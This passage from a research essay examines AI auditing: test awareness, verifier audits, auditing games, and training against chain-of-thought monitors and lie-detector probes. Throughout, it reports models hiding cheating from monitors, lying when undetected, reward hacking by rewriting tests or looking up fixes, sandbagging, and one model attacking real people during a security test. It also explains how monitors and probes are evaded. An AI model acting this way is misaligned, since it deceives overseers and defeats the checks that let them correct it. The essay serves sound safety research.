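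Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to what an auditor needs than the 96% figure. As cheema describes it, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity examines each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test influenced a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the influence was, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

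Counting how often a model mentions a test is less informative. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected tests less often, or written about them less. Models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. It also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that they were being monitored.

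Bad behaviour is still important evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, during a security test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by getting malicious code into their software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that wrongly decides it is in a test can do real damage, so Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

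Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real conversations, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, although their simulated tools still differed from the real ones. Developers can also change what the model believes about the test and report how much its behaviour changes as a result. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that search for failures. Monitoring real use helps because it does not depend on disguising a test, but it finds failures only after the model is in use.

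### A good verifier that appears to get worse

Developers also audit their verifiers, and a verifier's audit score can fall just because the policy has improved. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks in which an output must meet two requirements and a verifier checks only one of them. Suppose a literature review succeeds only if every study it cites exists (F) and it reports those studies correctly (M). A component verifier checks only F. The developer audits this verifier by comparing its scores with an expert's verdicts on whole reviews.

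The usual measure for such a comparison is the AUC, which is the chance that the verifier scores a random successful output above a random failed one, counting a tie as half. A perfect verifier of F always scores a successful review above one that cites a nonexistent study. But it gives the same score to a successful review and to one that only misreports real studies, because both meet F. Let q be the share of failed reviews that meet F and fail only on M. Then

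AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross.

A_own is the verifier's AUC against the failures it is supposed to catch, those that don't meet F. A_cross is its AUC against failures that do meet F. For a perfect verifier of F, A_own is 1 and A_cross is ½, so the overall AUC is 1 − q/2.

Suppose 80 of 100 failed reviews cite nonexistent studies at the start of training. Then q, the share of failures without this fault, is 0.2, and a verifier that detects the fault perfectly has an AUC of 0.9. If training teaches the policy to cite real studies, so that only 4 of every 100 failures still have the fault, q rises to 0.96. The AUC falls to 0.52, barely better than guessing, although the verifier still detects the fault perfectly.

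Cieślak and Łubiński observed this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where they required a particular answer format. Training raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98%, and the share that met every requirement from 30% to 65%. The format verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. Its AUC was still 0.995 against answers in the wrong format.

When q is this high, the overall AUC cannot show how well the verifier does its own job. With q at 0.96 and an AUC of 0.506, A_own could be 1 if A_cross were 0.485, or 0 if A_cross were 0.527. The audit can even favour a worse verifier. In an engine-design task, an imperfect verifier of F had an A_own of 0.966 and, because its scores also carried a little information about M, an A_cross of 0.519. With q at 0.97, its overall AUC was 0.532, compared with 0.515 for a perfect verifier of F. The perfect verifier would have scored higher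 only if q had been below 0.64.

Acting on such an audit can damage the verifier. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this on programs for analysing heart recordings, where F was the requirement that a program fit a device's limits on time and memory. They built two types of verifier for programs from each of two language models, and all four verifiers began with a perfect AUC for F. They then retrained the verifiers on programs from the trained policies, using overall success as the label. This lowered the AUC for F on programs from the untrained policies to between 0.52 and 0.91. Retraining with correct labels for F still lowered it to 0.77 in one case, because the trained policy produced too few programs that failed F for the verifier to learn from. Adding an equal number of programs from the untrained policy to the retraining data kept the AUC at 1.000 in all four cases.

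A developer who retrained on overall success whenever the AUC dropped by 0.05 would have replaced all four perfect verifiers. When the researchers used the retrained verifiers to help choose the best of 16 programs, the share of chosen programs that broke the device's limits rose from 14.8% to 17.9%.

The remedy is to measure the verifier against failures of the component it checks. This takes more work as the policy improves. With q at 0.96, an expert has to examine an average of 25 failed reviews to find one that cites a nonexistent study. Reusing failures from earlier policies avoids this work, provided they still resemble the failures the verifier has to catch.

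Cieślak and Łubiński used small verifiers, did not retrain a verifier based on a large language model, and do not claim that any developer follows this exact procedure. A falling AUC can also be a real warning. In another experiment, a generator learned to exploit a verifier, which then rated the generator's designs 0.9999 for feasibility when only 1.8% were feasible. The overall AUC alone does not distinguish this from a case where the verifier is perfect and the policy has improved.

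### An auditor that misses a hidden behaviour

Auditors may also fail to find a problem. Auditing games measure how often this happens by giving auditors a model with a planted behaviour. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an early auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal that objective, then had teams who did not know the objective investigate the model with auditing tools. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

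The result shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%, even for that one model. This uncertainty matters a great deal when an audit finds nothing. Suppose that one model in five has a hidden objective and that auditors never report one in a model that has none. If auditors find 75% of hidden objectives, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance that the model has one from 20% to 6%. If they find only 19%, the chance is still 17%.

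A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because nobody can play it again after learning the answer. In December 2025, AISI published a game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). *AuditBench* makes comparisons easier to repeat by running auditing tools on a varied collection of models with planted behaviours. It uses models trained not to reveal these behaviours when asked directly, because otherwise the behaviours would be too easy to detect.

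The answer key can be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 *AuditBench* models showed the behaviours their makers had intended, using two conditions set in advance. A model had to show the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed that of an ordinary Qwen3-14B model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 models passed. For the other six, an auditor who reported no hidden behaviour might have been right but would have been marked wrong if scored against the makers' description.

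The researchers then tried their own method, which retrains a limited number of a model's parameters to bring out hidden behaviour, and it worked on all seven models. This is encouraging, but a method that worked on only 65% of such models would still succeed on all seven about one time in twenty. The screening also removed models that showed the behaviour only occasionally when triggered, and those models may be harder to audit.

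A game should also include ordinary models that hide nothing, because an auditor who suspects every model would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose that 5% of models hide something, and that an auditor catches 75% of those but also accuses 10% of the ordinary models. About 72% of the accusations would then be false.

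## What happens when an auditing tool becomes part of the reward?

Some auditing tools examine how a model reached an output as well as the output itself. A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads another model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes to produce each word. If a model writes in its reasoning that a study found no benefit but that reporting one would score better, a monitor can catch the invented finding without opening the study.

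Some auditing tools are tempting to use as rewards because they take little enough compute to run on every output and they catch errors that the grader accepts. Training on them has made some models honest, but in other cases it has produced obfuscation, where the model continues a bad behaviour in a form the tool no longer detects.

### Penalties on written reasoning

The best-known early experiment is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. They trained a model on programming tasks and used a monitor to penalise reasoning that revealed cheating, such as making the tests pass without writing the required function. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reports that the model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning.

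The monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its code edits or other actions. Baker and colleagues chose this design to study the pressure on reasoning by itself. In a comment on the paper, Josh Levy argued that the design also made hiding the easiest response, because the model only had to change its reasoning and could go on cheating in the code. If the monitor had seen everything, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both the reasoning and the actions.

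Google later ran into the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the model's written reasoning was exposed to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the exposure, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline.

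Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, of which the model mentioned 89, there were 126 by the end, of which it mentioned about 80. The number it did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. A monitor could still have found most of the hacks, but its counts would have been misleading. A developer who assumed that the model was still failing to mention 11% of hacks would have concluded that hacking had fallen by about 10%. One who counted hacking terms would have thought that it had more than halved. Google could see the rise because it also examined the solutions. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

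Penalising only final outputs, with a judge that never sees the reasoning, does not fully protect the reasoning. Baker and colleagues had proposed this approach, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that the reasoning can still become less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Reasoning also comes before the output and influences it, so if safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, training reinforces both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies another cause, a reward that does not properly specify the task.

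### Lie detectors that made models honest

Cundy and Gleave (2025), researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested a less direct use of a detector in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They used a probe to help people label training data. They built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. In one, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app that recently recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

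The procedure assumes that cheap labellers prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it:

1. The researchers train a probe on 5% of the examples, for which they know which answer is the lie.
2. They run the probe on the remaining examples. If it flags an answer, an expensive labeller who prefers the truth reviews it.
3. Simulated labellers choose between the two answers as if the truth were worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. They prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie only 12% of the time.
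4. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the policy trains on its scores.

With GRPO, some policies ended up lying in more than 85% of their responses. Others became honest if either the probe's detection rate or the penalty for moving away from the starting model was high enough. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* puts the shift from lying to honesty at a detection rate between about 70% and 80%.

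Simple arithmetic would put the required detection rate much lower. At a detection rate of d, a lie earns 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d on average, which is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth once d exceeds one third. But this assumes that the policy keeps telling the same mixture of lies. If it shifts towards lies that the probe misses, each of those earns 2, however many others the probe catches. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that the best policy under their reward still lies whenever it can do so undetected. A better probe probably helps because it leaves fewer such lies for training to find.

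The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far training can follow this incentive. GRPO here maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a policy that either tells the truth or tells undetected lies, which earn 1 more, the optimum is

lies / truth = (starting ratio) × e^(1/β).

If the starting model tells one such lie in 100 answers, training raises the share of lies to about 3% with β = 1, 60% with β = 0.2 and more than 99% with β = 0.1. The model can therefore shift abruptly from honesty to lying as β falls, and the value at which it shifts depends on how honest it was at the start. In the experiment, the starting model had learned to imitate the labellers' preferred answers, which included undetected lies. A better probe therefore also made the starting model more honest.

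The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The policy generates nothing during this training, so it has little chance to discover which lies go unpunished. The trained policy lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. However, methods in which the policy learns from its own outputs usually produce better models.

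These results do not contradict those of Baker and colleagues. The probe read the original model's internal activity and influenced only the labels, so the policy gained nothing by changing its own activity. The lies were also unusually easy to define, because each contradicted a fact stated earlier in the conversation.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

The main experiments used a model with eight billion parameters. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. Scale could have helped or hurt, because larger models separate honest from deceptive answers more clearly in their internal activity, which improves the probe, but are also better at exploiting a flawed reward. At a detection rate of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% in the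 smallest model, which had one billion parameters, to 14% in the largest. The decline was statistically robust at detection rates of 80% and above, and less regular below that.

The remaining 14% is worrying because it shows that the probe, although it improved training, became worse at auditing the model it had helped to train. If the probe had still caught 99% of lies after training, undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of responses, even if the model always lied. Since they made up 14%, the probe must have caught at most 86% of the trained model's lies.

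The probe also has to be trained on data similar to the answers it will check. When Hollinsworth and colleagues set a probe trained on DolusChat to catch 90% of lies, it wrongly flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers and 1.9% of a Qwen model's. Probes trained on other collections of lies left just as little deception undetected, but they wrongly flagged 3.7% to 14% of the Llama model's honest answers and 43% to 67% of the Qwen model's. Half the answers in DolusChat are honest, so experts using the worst of these probes would have to review nearly four fifths of all answers, compared with a little under half for the probe trained on DolusChat.

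A cheaper variant skips the expert's review and automatically gives flagged answers a negative reward. It worked almost as well as the full procedure when false alarms were rare, but it penalises honest answers when false alarms are common. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore advise developers to spend first on varied, representative data for the probe.

*The Obfuscation Atlas*, another FAR.AI study, used probes in the reward for programming tasks. The models learned to cheat by writing the expected test results directly into their programs. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, obfuscation emerged. Sometimes the model's internal activity changed so that the probe no longer responded, and sometimes its output presented the cheat as justified. But when the penalties for detected deception and for moving away from the starting model were both large enough, training produced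 honest policies.

FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) reports "a surprising lack of optimization against probes" in its work on programming tasks. It argues that probes are harder to defeat in ordinary reinforcement learning than monitors that read text, for three reasons. Entirely new internal representations are difficult to learn late in training, suppressing existing ones tends to damage a model's abilities, and ordinary training puts less pressure on internal activity than on outputs. This explanation is reasonable, but it applies less well when the developer adds a probe to the reward, because doing so puts more pressure on internal activity.

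Penalising a model for moving away from its starting point does not always keep it honest either. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that adding this penalty led a model to cheat while saying in its reasoning that it was solving the problem. Without the penalty, the model became more misaligned in other ways. The starting model's reasoning presumably described honest problem-solving, so the penalty may have kept the reasoning similar even after the behaviour changed.

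### When the two parts of the reward conflict

Kaufmann and colleagues offer a way to predict which kind of result to expect. Their paper, *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, divides the reward into two parts:

total reward = reward for the output + reward for the reasoning.

The rewards for reasoning and for outputs are aligned if reasoning that earns more also leads to outputs that earn more, in conflict if it leads to outputs that earn less, and orthogonal if the reward for reasoning does not affect the output. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that aligned rewards make reasoning more useful to a monitor, conflicting rewards make it less useful, and orthogonal rewards do not change its usefulness. They classified a set of training environments in advance and then trained language models in them. Conflicting rewards did make the reasoning less useful to a monitor, and they were also difficult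 to optimise.

The literature-review case shows why conflict does damage. Honest reviews earn 0.8 on average and invented findings earn 1. Suppose a monitor subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions inventing a finding. Open invention then earns 0.5 and dies out, but silent invention still earns 1. If silent invention starts at one review in 1,000 and honest work at one in five, they become equally common at about t = 26. Without the monitor, invention became as common as honest work at t = 15. The penalty delays the exploit but leaves a form of it that the monitor can't detect. A larger penalty would not change this, because it never applies to silent invention.

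However, a model may find it harder to construct a convincing invention without writing down its plan, in which case some silent inventions will fail. If this lowers their average reward by h, honest work earns more whenever h exceeds 0.2, the exploit's lead. Kaufmann and colleagues found that conflicting rewards are difficult to optimise, which suggests that h can be substantial. But h is probably shrinking, since newer models can solve longer problems without writing any working.

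A developer can also remove the conflict by fixing the reward for the output. If better grading made invented findings earn less than honest ones, the monitor would push training in the same direction as the grader. A reward for reasoning in clear English is probably close to orthogonal to the reward for the output. The essay makes a similar guess, that rewarding legible reasoning is much less dangerous than penalising signs of cheating.

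Daniel Kokotajlo had proposed a stricter rule in a commentary on Baker and colleagues' work. He said that rewards for the process and rewards for the outcome are fine separately but should not be mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues' results suggest that mixing them is harmful only when the two rewards conflict.

There is also some evidence that aligned rewards help, although even a reward meant to preserve a monitor can be hacked. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that its training method made models easier to monitor by tying their reasoning more closely to their final actions. As a comparison, the researchers rewarded longer reasoning. The reasoning grew longer but became harder to monitor, and after 50 steps 179 of 800 attempts failed to finish. On one set of programming tasks, the model padded its reasoning with copies of its own program. The monitor then caught some cheating, but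 almost always by reading the copied code.

### The dispute over training on detectors

Eliezer Yudkowsky stated the classic objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

In 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should never train a model on what their interpretability techniques reveal, and called doing so "The Most Forbidden Technique". Under his rule, developers may train on a model's output, but not on the method that produced it or on what an interpretability technique shows about that method. They rely on the technique to detect misbehavior, and if they train on it, they will lose sight of what the model is doing where they most need to see it.

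Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for outputs, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to forbid it for internal activity. The effects have to be determined by experiment. Some goals may also be easiest to specify using internal activity, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason, rather than only because it knows that someone is watching.

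Nanda warns critics against an "isolated demand for rigor", meaning a strict standard applied to training on internal activity but not to training on outputs. This charge does not fit the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who opposes training on any proxy, including human judgements of outputs. He argues that such training rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. He would rather write goals directly into a model, using a much deeper understanding of its internals than anyone has today.

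One reason to treat outputs and internal activity differently, according to Bronson Schoen, is that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning and then the internal activity, while one who trains on the internal activity has no earlier stage left to check. If the bad behaviour then disappears from view, the obvious possibility is that the internal activity has become obfuscated. Schoen considers it essential to have a held-out detector that the developer is confident training has not compromised.

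Nanda answers that "held-out detector" is a broad category. If simple probes break, more complex ones may still work, and a probe for one concept can fail while probes for others keep working. Nanda is more worried about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, because this could teach a model to have no representations that any probe can read. If the model is trained against a frozen probe instead, a developer can probably train a new probe on the finished model. Nanda concedes that regularly retraining the probe would probably make the model's training more effective, so developers will be tempted to do it.

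The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Yudkowsky accepts that training on a detector creates some pressure towards good behaviour, and Nanda accepts that training on written reasoning has turned out to be different from training on outputs. The experiments support both points, since similar methods have produced both honest and evasive models. The two sides disagree about how likely another detector is to notice when the training has gone wrong.

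### Dividing the checks

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a compromise in which a developer assembles varied checks, trains on some of them and keeps the others for evaluation. This works only if the checks fail in different cases. Suppose detectors A and B each miss 10% of misbehaviour, and the developer trains on A. The misbehaviour that survives will mostly be the kinds A misses. If the detectors' failures are independent, B catches 90% of what A misses. If 8% of misbehaviour escapes both detectors, B catches only 20% of what A misses, although its accuracy on misbehaviour in general is the same in both cases.

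Training on several checks at once may also make evasion harder. In Anthropic's study *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, researchers rewarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 for inserting hidden flaws in code without alerting monitors. One monitor saw only the code, and the other also saw the model's reasoning. When only one monitor was part of the reward, the model learned to get past it. When both were, reasoning did not help the model insert flaws more often without alerting the monitor that saw its reasoning. The code-only monitor remained useful after training against the other one, which supports keeping a check out of the reward. The study tested only one model, which is now old.

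The essay goes further, suggesting that with enough variety, a developer might train on every check and still be more likely to get good behaviour than hidden misbehaviour. Commenters objected that a held-out check is needed to test that conclusion, and one said that having no such check should count as an emergency. The essay replies that parents rarely leave some situations out of their children's upbringing just to test whether the rest has worked. But the analogy, which the author admits is imperfect, does not solve the problem of measuring whether training has worked.

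A held-out check must also start out accurate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a detector of strategic deception requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers currently lack them. DolusChat avoids the problem by defining a lie as a contradiction of stated facts, but such a contradiction is weak evidence of what the model intended. The lack of labelled examples makes Nanda's empirical question harder to answer, because researchers can't tell how much training has reduced a detector's accuracy if they couldn't measure that accuracy beforehand.

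### How much must training generalise?

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* formalizes the decision by dividing the models that training might produce into three groups. Aligned models behave as intended, weak schemers are misaligned in ways the monitor detects at least some of the time, and strong schemers are misaligned in ways that evade it. Their respective probabilities are a, w and s, which add up to 1. The essay assumes that training on the monitor eliminates the weak schemers.

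If training does nothing else, the probability of a strong schemer rises from s to s/(a + s). The hope is that training also makes aligned models more likely relative to strong schemers. The generalisation coefficient k measures this:

k = (ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training) / (the same ratio before).

The probability of a strong schemer after training is then s/(s + ka). This is no greater than s if s + ka is at least 1, and since a + w + s = 1, the condition becomes

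k ≥ 1 + w/a.

The table applies the formula to four cases, each with a 10% chance of a strong schemer before training.

| Aligned before training | Weak schemer before training | Strong schemer after training if k = 1 | k needed to avoid an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 11% | 1.125 |
| 60% | 30% | 14% | 1.5 |
| 30% | 60% | 25% | 3 |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 9 |

The more often a monitor finds scheming, the more training has to generalise to be worthwhile. According to the essay, this is because examples from many separately trained models show that weak schemers are common, so training has more of them to turn into something else, and some may become strong schemers. Many examples from one model, by contrast, may make training more effective by helping to show what the developer wants.

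An increase in strong schemers can still be acceptable. In the third row, the total chance of a schemer falls from 70% to 25%. A developer about to give an AI system control over something critical might accept the increase in return, since a weak schemer could also cause a catastrophe there. A developer whose other safeguards would contain a strong schemer might accept it too. But the essay assumes that the developer has no better option, such as using the evidence to find and correct the cause of the scheming.

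One commenter points out that discarding weak schemers and training again from scratch, as in MacDermott's example, corresponds to k = 1 if the attempts are independent. Training on the monitor is therefore safer than discarding models only if k is greater than 1. If training favours evasion, k is less than 1 and training on the monitor is worse than discarding models. The commenter also notes that the boundary between weak and strong schemers is probably fuzzy and depends on how hard people look.

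### An experiment on correlated failures

The essay proposes estimating k by building several monitors that researchers believe to be uncorrelated, training against some and evaluating with the others. In a minimal version, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, using detector A in the reward for only one copy, and then run detector B on both. If A found less misbehaviour in the copy trained against it but B did not, training would have taught that copy to evade A. Repeating this with different pairs of detectors would show which ones tend to fail together.

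The result could be badly wrong if training on A also weakens B. Suppose 60% of models are aligned, 30% are weak schemers that A detects and 10% are strong schemers that A misses. B initially detects 90% of the strong schemers, so the ratio of apparently aligned models to detected strong schemers is 61 to 9, or about 7. Training on A then eliminates the weak schemers without any generalisation, leaving about 86% aligned models and 14% strong schemers. If B now detects only 20% of the strong schemers, the ratio appears to be about 34. The researchers would conclude that k is 5 when it is really 1.

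To avoid this mistake, at least some of the tasks need a true answer that does not depend on any detector. A program can provide one for cheating on software tests, and DolusChat provides one for contradictions of stated facts. Nobody has such an answer for scheming in general. The essay says that a good result in the measured settings would not guarantee the same generalisation in other settings. A commenter doubts that researchers can find enough uncorrelated monitors today to run the experiment.

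### Who has to prove that training is safe?

Nanda and Schoen also disagree about what should happen while the evidence is missing, so better measurements would not settle the whole dispute. Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes obfuscation, and calls this an inverted burden of proof. Companies' incentives make this worse, because a model trained on a detector scores better on that detector whether or not the model has improved. Schoen's example is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that teaches models to reason about written safety rules. Schoen says OpenAI used it without showing that it avoids obfuscation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* calls the method probably safe, partly because its later reinforcement learning stage, at least in the original paper, used a judge that did not see the reasoning.

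Nanda fears the opposite mistake, that researchers will abandon a promising approach because of untested assumptions. If a company adopted such a technique carelessly, Nanda expects that outside researchers could easily show any obfuscation, but thinks they would also have to show that the damaged detector was useful, or that the technique had failed at its purpose and only broken the evaluation. Written reasoning clearly meets that standard of usefulness, but Nanda doubts that most tools for reading internal activity do yet.

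These positions are compatible if Nanda's applies to research and Schoen's to released models. Experiments on small models can go wrong without much harm, and the FAR.AI results would not exist if researchers had treated the technique as forbidden. For a model that a company intends to release, Schoen's standard is more reasonable, because wrongly adopting a technique is harder to notice than wrongly avoiding one. The company may see only that its detector has stopped raising alarms, whereas if it had wrongly avoided the technique, it would see a weaker model.

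The right standard also depends on which failure the detector targets. An author reply in the comments on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* argues that training is reasonable for failures that are frequent and individually minor, such as deliberate underperformance. Seeing the same failure again adds little information, and removing it makes the model more useful for safety research. By contrast, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it, and a detector can support that decision only if the absence of a flag is still evidence that the model isn't scheming.

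## How can audit findings improve a model without becoming its target?

An audit that finds invented studies in a model's literature reviews is useful only if the developer acts on it, but any action puts some pressure on later models to pass the same audit. The developer can discard the model and train another, repair the tasks that taught it to invent studies, or leave flagged reviews out of training. The developer can also train on flagged reviews but confine what the model learns from them to parameters that are later deleted, teach the model why inventing studies is wrong, or penalise it for each flagged review. These options are listed roughly in order of how directly the audit's verdicts shape the final weights, from least to most.

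### Retraining the model and repairing its tasks

Discarding a model that fails an audit changes no weights, but discarding models until one passes still selects for models that fool the audit. In MacDermott's example, half of the models that passed were misaligned. A more practical problem is that a new training run on the same tasks will often produce the same behavior. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems that it could pass by replacing the test function with its own. They repeated the training ten times, mainly changing the order of the problems, and the model learned to hack every time.

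People can use audit findings to repair the task, removing the cause of the exploits the audit found. They identify where the reward is wrong and correct it for every output, flagged or not. Since the auditor's verdict on a single output never enters the reward, the policy gains nothing during that run by fooling the auditor. However, exploits that the auditor missed remain in the repaired task, and the policy can still learn them.

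Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes such repairs for a large training run. The larger of its two models has about a trillion parameters, and each training step used about 25,000 attempts at tasks, mostly in programming. Like the Qwen Team's agents, Xiaomi's sometimes looked up a published fix instead of working one out. One agent, asked to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest, installed a newer version and read the corrected code.

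Before training, a coding agent attempted each programming task four times. An auditing agent then judged the attempts for itself and compared its verdicts with the test results. A solution that passed the tests but looked wrong suggested that the tests were too lenient, and one that failed but looked right suggested that they were too strict. The team also removed build logs, cached solutions and each project's later history, and restricted network access.

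A "hack agent" then searched the cleaned environments for remaining exploits. It found many that the team had not seen in training, and kept finding more as the team made repairs. The team repeated the process until the agent found none in any environment. They also audited attempts throughout training and used the findings to make further repairs.

Developers can also make honest work succeed more often. In Wong and colleagues' programming environment, a program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing. If every program compiles and the model honestly solves a share s of the problems, a successful hack leads honest work by

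3.5 − (0.5 + 3s) = 3(1 − s).

The lead is 2.4 on the harder set, where the model can solve 20% of the problems at the start, and about 1.5 on the easier set, where it can solve 49%. Without any monitor, hacking took over in every run on the harder set but in only 60% of runs on the easier one. It also appeared about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set changed the results only slightly.

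Relying on repairs may not be enough, because as agents become more capable and their tasks longer, the number of possible exploits may grow faster than people can find and close them. A patch makes one exploit harder to reach, but if the reward is still wrong, another exploit may still score highest. The policy can also test the reward millions of times, while people have limited information about which unusual outputs they would accept.

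Xiaomi's experience partly supports this objection, because each round of repairs exposed further weaknesses. An AI agent speeds up the search for exploits, but it can report only those it recognises. It could find every leaked answer in a set of literature-review tasks and still miss a plausible misreading of a study. But the objection is about unlimited optimisation, and repairs may still help in a finite run. Many exploits come from ordinary mistakes, such as leaving the answer in a cache.

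A task that cannot be solved honestly is another such mistake, because only cheating can earn its reward. A developer could let the agent report that a required file is missing, and use a separate check to test whether the report is true. To discourage false reports, the developer could have the agent state the probability p that its report will be upheld, and subtract (p − o)² from its reward, where o is 1 if the report is upheld and 0 otherwise. The expected penalty is smallest when the agent states the true probability. But the separate check is another verifier that the agent might learn to fool.

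### Leaving flagged outputs out of training

Screening means dropping flagged outputs before calculating the training update. Suppose the policy writes four reviews. The first invents a study and passes, the second is honest and passes, and the other two fail, so their rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If a monitor flags the first review and the developer sets its reward to 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The first review then has an advantage of −0.25 and the honest one +0.75, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the developer instead screens out the first review, the mean of the remaining three rewards is one third. The honest review then has an advantage of about +0.67, and the first review has no direct effect on the update.

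Screening therefore withholds a reward without teaching the model to avoid the behaviour. An invention the monitor misses still passes, so screening can favour undetected exploits even though it never penalises detected ones.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, compared ways of reducing reward hacking. In its programming environment, penalties based on the true labels kept hacking near zero, while screening with the same labels let it rise to 0.9%. One probable reason, which also appeared in Li and colleagues' experiments, is that correct programs that replaced the test function didn't count as hacks, so they stayed in training and reinforced the habit.

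When monitors made mistakes, penalties still suppressed hacking more reliably than screening did, but they reduced programming ability more. Hacking rose above 20% in four of the screening runs and only one of the penalty runs. At similar levels of monitor accuracy, the models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. Screening also became unstable if it removed too many outputs. In one run, a probe eventually flagged more than half of all outputs, and the hacks it missed came to dominate the small batches that remained. These comparisons used only three runs per condition, and results varied widely between runs.

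Wong and colleagues' later study used ten runs per condition and found a clearer advantage for screening with probes. Under screening, the model did not learn to change its internal activity to avoid the probe, but it could still learn kinds of hacking that the probe had missed from the start. With a language model as the judge, screening had no clear benefit over a penalty.

### Confining what a hack teaches

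Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, let the model learn to hack, but try to confine the habit to parameters they can delete. Their method is called GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning:

1. They freeze the original model and add two small groups of neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter.
2. The model attempts the tasks with both adapters switched on. A monitor marks the hacks it recognises but does not change their reward.
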